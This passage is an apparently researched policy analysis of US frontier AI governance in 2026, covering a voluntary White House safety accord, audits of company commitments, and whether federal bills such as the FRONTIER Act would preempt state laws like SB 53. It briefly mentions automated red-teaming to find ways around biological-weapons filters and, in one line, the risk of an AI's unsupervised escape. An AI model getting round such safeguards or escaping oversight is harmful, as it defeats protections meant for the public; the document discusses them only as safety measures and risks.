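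Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

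Amodei had proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and he writes that the accord recommends similar steps. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. This part of the accord could matter more than the audits, because an evaluator who sees daily work could notice a skipped test long before a yearly auditor would. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away.

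### Have companies kept their promises?

The most direct study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

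The study could count only public evidence, so the zeros show that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept one of their most important promises. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas of safety, whether or not they have made promises in those areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, with Mistral in last place. xAI failed even though it has a published policy. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so its standards are demanding, but that does not explain the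 large differences between companies.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its change log that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

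Anthropic has met other goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before its deadline. Anthropic had promised that the system would match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This goal was measurable, which makes it more useful than a promise to test "appropriately", though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

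### The case for and against relying on promises

The main argument for voluntary rules is that companies can change them faster than legislatures can pass laws. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. California's legislature took about nine months to pass SB 53.

Companies also know more than legislators about how their models work. GovAI notes that company policies became a foundation for the California, New York and European rules. Companies can drop a method that works badly. Anthropic built its first policy on numbered safety levels, which an early law might have fixed in place, and has since largely given them up.

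But a company can weaken a promise as quickly as it can improve one, and it is most likely to do so when the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's models were approaching the thresholds when it dropped its commitment to pause. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic may have been right that the old rule no longer made sense, but a rule gives the public little protection if the company drops it when it is about to apply.

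Uneven adoption is an even harder problem for voluntary rules to solve. Strict safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI don't prevent someone from making a virus with help from a capable model whose developer has no safety policy, and that virus would be as dangerous as one made with help from any other company's model.

Leading companies accept much of this criticism. Anthropic concludes in its policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations, and Amodei now proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Such companies would gain if the law imposed on their rivals costs that they already bear, so their support is partly self-interested, but that does not make their argument wrong.

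A law could make voluntary rules harder to abandon while still letting companies change them quickly in most cases. It could let a company tighten its policy immediately but require 60 days' public notice before loosening it, with an exception for urgent security problems. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but critics would have had 60 days to respond before the change took effect.

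## Whether federal rules should replace state laws

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law is unenforceable when a company cannot obey both it and federal law. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, even where there is no conflict. This is called express preemption. If a statute has no such clause, courts decide whether Congress meant to displace state law anyway, for example because a state rule would obstruct the federal one.

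A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The federal minimum wage, generally $7.25 an hour, is a floor, and about thirty states require more. Federal law on cigarette packets is a ceiling, so no state can add its own health warning. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, California could demand reports within 24 hours only if the federal deadline were a floor.

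### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The broadest proposal was a moratorium that the House put into its 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions for general laws and for laws that made AI easier to adopt. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. Its supporters cut the period to five years as a compromise, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

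President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 relied on pressure. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and it threatened some of the states' federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order named only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems.

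The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. The framework recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws and bar states from regulating the development of models, but let states keep their general laws on matters such as fraud. Like the order, the framework did not displace any state law by itself.

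The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, was the first of these proposals to combine preemption with detailed duties for frontier developers. It would have barred states from acting to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant everything a developer did before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe enough. States would have kept their general laws, their ordinary rules on lawsuits, and their power over what happens after a model is released. Both the ban and the draft's system of outside audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

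In July the sponsors narrowed the ban but made it permanent. The FRONTIER Act names three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- what a developer discloses about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and assessments of how it manages that risk;
- reports of safety incidents to a government.

States could still regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and pass general laws that don't target AI developers.

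The newest proposals would let states set stricter rules than Congress. Representative Trahan's revisions of 19 November would reportedly preserve stronger state laws, and on the same day the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act described their plan as a federal minimum. Both came two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections will not end the differences between states but could produce a federal standard.

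### Four state laws under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would affect SB 53, the Illinois audit duty, California's AB 2013 and a typical child-safety law for chatbots. AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 and the Illinois audit duty did not exist when the Senate rejected the moratorium, so their moratorium entries show how it would have applied to them.

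| Proposal | SB 53 | Illinois audit | AB 2013 | Child-safety law for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Great American AI Act | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, if "new" means any added duty | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Kept | Kept |
| FRONTIER Act, if "new" means adopted later | Kept | Probably kept | Kept | Kept |
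| November proposals | Kept where stronger | Kept where stronger | Kept | Kept |

Commentators disagreed about which state laws the June draft would override. Some thought it would override only the three on catastrophic risk. But *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (Your AI Reference, 2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office also listed AB 2013 and part of AB 1008, a California privacy law. Trahan is one of the draft's sponsors, so the document is good evidence against the narrower reading.

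Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also rejects the narrow reading. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than the legislature's label. He cites a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses.

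The same reasoning makes chatbot laws hard to classify. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. If a company can comply by checking ages and filtering answers, the law regulates a product after release, and the June draft would not have displaced it. If the company can realistically comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock counts Idaho's chatbot law among these uncertain cases. He is more confident that the draft would have displaced parts of a Texas law that prohibit developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

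The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem, because its exceptions name laws that protect minors. A chatbot law meant to protect suicidal adults would need a different exception, but it would probably survive as a rule about the use of AI, as long as it placed no duties on developers over how they train, test or release a model.

AB 2013 is also safer under the July bill, which bans state rules requiring disclosure of training information only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 requires a general summary of training data, which mainly helps people concerned about copyright or privacy. But the bill would prevent a state from requiring developers to reveal whether they had trained a model on virology papers so that officials could judge how useful it would be for making weapons.

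SB 53 would lose most of its content if the bill displaced existing laws. Its safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all fall within the three subjects. Its duty to follow a framework may not, because following a plan is not a disclosure, an outside audit or a report.

That gap could matter more for future laws. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, does not fit any of the three subjects either. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would stop a state from making a company publish a safety plan but not from making it build a safe model. A developer would argue that such a duty obstructs the federal system, and that the exception for rules on AI use implies states cannot regulate development. The state could answer that Congress chose to preempt only the three subjects it listed. The sponsors probably did not intend to protect the strictest kind of state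 law while blocking the mildest, so they should say which outcome they want.

### Would the FRONTIER Act displace laws already in force?

The answer depends on the meaning of "new," which the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives does not define. The word has two plausible readings.

If a new obligation means one that did not exist before, as it does in ordinary speech, the bill would leave SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in force and stop other states from passing similar laws. The drafting history supports this reading, because the June draft said states could not "continue in effect" certain laws and the July bill dropped those words.

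An obligation could also be "new" if it adds to what federal law requires. This reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because states could not "adopt or enforce" such laws. If the bill covered only laws adopted later, the ban on adopting them would make the ban on enforcing them largely unnecessary. This reading also fits the sponsors' stated aim of uniform national standards, as reported in Ripon Advance, because if the three existing laws survived, the largest companies would have to follow them as well as the federal rules.

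The first reading is somewhat more natural, but a company with a lot at stake would argue for the second. A court might not favor the states in a close case, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that when a statute contains an express preemption clause, judges should focus on its wording without presuming that state law survives.

Some cases are difficult even under the first reading. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in 2026, but no company has to hire an auditor until January 2028. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the audit obligation would arguably count as new, even though Illinois adopted it before the bill passed. If California later shortened its deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, the bill might prohibit the change as a new state obligation, even though federal law would already require the same deadline. Any rule that New York's AI office issued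 under the RAISE Act after the bill passed could face a similar challenge.

Under the second reading, there would be a year in which California could not enforce its framework requirement and the federal one had not yet begun. The ban on state rules has no delayed starting date, so it would apply from 1 March 2027. Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework or hire a compliance auditor until 1 March 2028.

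Congress could fix both problems with a few lines of statute that list the state laws it means to displace and suspend each state duty only once the matching federal duty takes effect.

### Developers too small for the federal duties

The ban on state rules protects any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless it only deploys one. This protection has no minimum size or compute threshold. The federal duties depend on both size and compute, so some developers would be free of a state requirement without having a federal one in its place.

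Alder, the invented company that earns $600 million a year, spends too little on AI to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. If the bill displaced the state laws, no government could make Alder publish a safety framework. Even if those laws survived, no other state could pass one like them. The same limits would apply to requiring an outside audit of Cedar, the invented research company that has spent $3 billion and has no revenue.

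The bill is less clear about developers of models below the compute threshold, who have no federal duties. A state apparently could not require them to report incidents, because that part of the ban covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier developer's frontier model. A state could therefore argue that the dangers of a smaller model fall outside this definition, which would leave the state free to require disclosures and audits. If a court agreed, Michigan could require an audit of a model that cost $6 million but not of one that cost $600 million.

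The sponsors could defend the gap as deliberate. Congress may decide that a small company should have no duties, and states could easily undo that decision if they were free to add duties of their own. This argument is reasonable for a start-up with ten employees but hard to apply to a company that can spend $3 billion on AI. Federal officials could also widen the gap by raising the revenue and spending thresholds, which would release more companies from the framework and audit requirements.

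A narrower clause would override a state duty only when federal law places a similar duty on the same company. States could then supervise Alder and Cedar until Congress chose to do so. Small developers would lose some protection from state rules, but Congress could preserve it by barring states from regulating developers below a certain size.

### The argument for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, praised the states' efforts as serious work but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines." The full argument for replacing state laws has four premises: state rules differ, the differences are costly, the federal government is better placed to regulate, and people will be at least as well protected afterward.

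State AI laws differ least on catastrophic risk, the field where the FRONTIER Act would preempt them. The three enacted laws in that field differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and registration rules, and in the Illinois audit requirement. State AI legislation as a whole is more varied, with thousands of bills considered on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and CSIS describes the states as laboratories testing a variety of approaches.

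The differences between state laws are now small but may grow. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million, and California may soon change its definitions. Supporters of a federal rule can fairly argue that Congress should act before states diverge, because companies and agencies will resist giving up systems they have already built. But waiting would show Congress which state rules work, so it could leave out the Illinois audits, for example, if they prove useless.

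The cost of differing rules depends on whether they conflict. A company can obey all three enacted laws by following the strictest on each point, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and can use most of the same safety framework in every state. If each additional state law cost a company $1 million a year, ten would take 2% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.02% at one with $50 billion. Most of the companies with the heaviest duties are closer to the $50 billion example.

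Small companies have a better case for preemption, but mostly of other laws. A start-up that sells hiring software may have to follow several states' rules on discrimination and privacy. It has no duties under the catastrophic-risk laws unless it trains a frontier model. The burden of discrimination and privacy rules doesn't justify preempting SB 53.

A more serious problem would arise if one state adopted a very strict rule. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so a California ban on releasing a certain kind of model could keep it from people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. This is the best reason for a federal ceiling on state rules. But Congress could address the problem without banning all state disclosure rules. It could wait until a state passed such a law and then respond, or it could prohibit states from blocking releases while still letting them require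 reports.

The federal government has large advantages over the states. It can use classified information, negotiate with other countries and write technical rules that apply nationwide. Bullock argues that AI could create grave national security dangers within ten years, and perhaps within two, and that only the federal government would have the resources and authority to deal with them. He also argues that it should start building the necessary expertise now, because it cannot do so in a few months.

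He also gives examples of what states struggle to do. The Illinois law doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write detailed rules for auditors, so he expects them to compete for clients by being lenient. In California, xAI could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its precautions only in general terms. Federal officials could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

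An agency with more capacity may still not use it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock thinks the legal authority would still be worth having in case attitudes change. That is a persuasive argument for a federal law, but the possibility that a federal agency won't act is also a reason to keep the states involved. California's attorney general investigated and sued OpenAI while Congress was still discussing what to require.

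The FRONTIER Act partly meets this concern by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. However, states could not write stricter rules, and a federal lawsuit would pause any state lawsuit.

The last premise, that federal protection will be equal, is the weakest. The FRONTIER Act would protect the public better than the state laws in several ways, through continuing assessments of the largest companies, a broader definition of incidents and emergency orders. It would do worse in others, because its ban on false statements is much narrower, it doesn't protect whistleblowers and it puts lighter duties on companies like Alder. Someone who mainly fears an unsupervised escape might prefer the federal bill, while someone who mainly distrusts what companies tell the public might prefer California's law. If the federal law were a floor, people in California would have the protections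 of both.

Even a federal law that matched state protections in 2027 might be inadequate by 2030. Bullock considers this a more important drawback of preemption than the loss of existing laws. SB 53 and its successors were meant as first steps, and he expects states to pass stronger laws as the dangers become harder to deny. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. A federal law that barred stronger state laws could therefore keep a framework written for 2026 models in place long after it had become too weak.

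Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework publicly proposed at the time, but concludes that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. He would accept a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress replaced state laws on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes much closer to this. But Bullock was writing about the June draft, whose ban would have ended after three years. The July bill's ban would last until Congress repealed it, which is harder to justify when the technology may change completely within a few years.

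The four premises make a good case for federal rules and a weaker case for barring states from setting stricter ones. Risks that cross state lines justify a national minimum, but stricter rules in California do not make those risks worse. If a federal bill needs some preemption to pass, the safest version would include a matching federal duty for each state duty it displaces, and the preemption would expire after a few years. Companies would get a single set of rules, but would need Congress to renew the preemption to keep it.

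### Positions of companies, states and advocates

OpenAI has changed its approach more than its goal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In its June 2026 blueprint, it accepts binding rules. As Khan explains, the company now proposes a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

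This approach addresses a common objection to the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. But it determines only where the first federal rules come from. If Congress copied SB 53 as a ceiling, California could no longer improve on its own law. A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, and Congress could adopt what worked.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In June 2025, Dario Amodei argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and called for a federal transparency standard. That September, the company endorsed SB 53 while saying it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws.

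State officials have also asked Congress to act without offering to give up their own powers, so an official who wants a federal law does not necessarily support preemption. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in May 2025. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

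The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it. Roll Call reported that Trahan had faced significant pushback over the planned ban on state laws before the draft came out. Bullock expected child-safety advocates and most of the AI safety community to drop their opposition if the sponsors could show that the draft displaced only the three state laws on catastrophic risk.

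The July changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had concerns about the June draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, she praised the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions," but still asked for improvements. Her reaction suggests that safety groups object mainly to losing more in state law than they gain in federal rules, and less to preemption itself.

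### Challenges to state laws in court

Courts could strike down state AI laws even if Congress does not act. A company challenging the laws on catastrophic risk might use arguments from lawsuits over three other kinds of AI law.

The most relevant lawsuit is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, filed in late 2025. The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. According to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI's two main arguments are that the summary of its training data would reveal trade secrets, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property, and that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

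On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief there arguing that the public needs more information about how AI systems work (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

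Lawfare explains that the result may depend on how strictly the court examines the law, and that its answer could affect other AI transparency laws. Courts are usually lenient when a state requires a company to disclose plain facts about its product, such as the ingredients in food, but stricter when the state makes it express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California children's privacy law that required companies to write reports on how their products might harm children.

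SB 53 requires companies to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date, as well as their assessments of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Those assessments are closer to opinions, so this part of the law is more open to legal challenge. California could reply that companies choose their own methods and conclusions, and that preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason as a state can have. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 expressly lets companies redact trade secrets.

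A company could also argue that a state law unduly burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A developer challenging a California law would need evidence that it placed a large burden on interstate trade, and that this burden clearly outweighed the benefits to Californians. Showing that the law affects its business in Texas would not be enough.

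The federal government has joined two other cases. One is xAI's suit against Colorado, filed on 9 April 2026, over SB 24-205. The law would have required AI companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, while allowing some discrimination intended to increase diversity. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* connects the intervention with both that order and the March framework.

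Before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a milder one. The administration still cited the repealed version in a July proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

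The equal protection argument would not help against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because none of them requires a company to consider anyone's race or sex. The Colorado case matters more as evidence that a state facing a federal lawsuit, a possible loss of broadband money and a well-funded company may weaken its law before a court rules.

A federal statute would end the argument about interstate trade, because the Constitution gives Congress power over that trade. The argument about forced speech would remain, since the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. If the Ninth Circuit decided that a government needs an exceptionally strong reason to make AI companies describe their risks, developers could use the ruling to challenge the FRONTIER Act's transparency reports.
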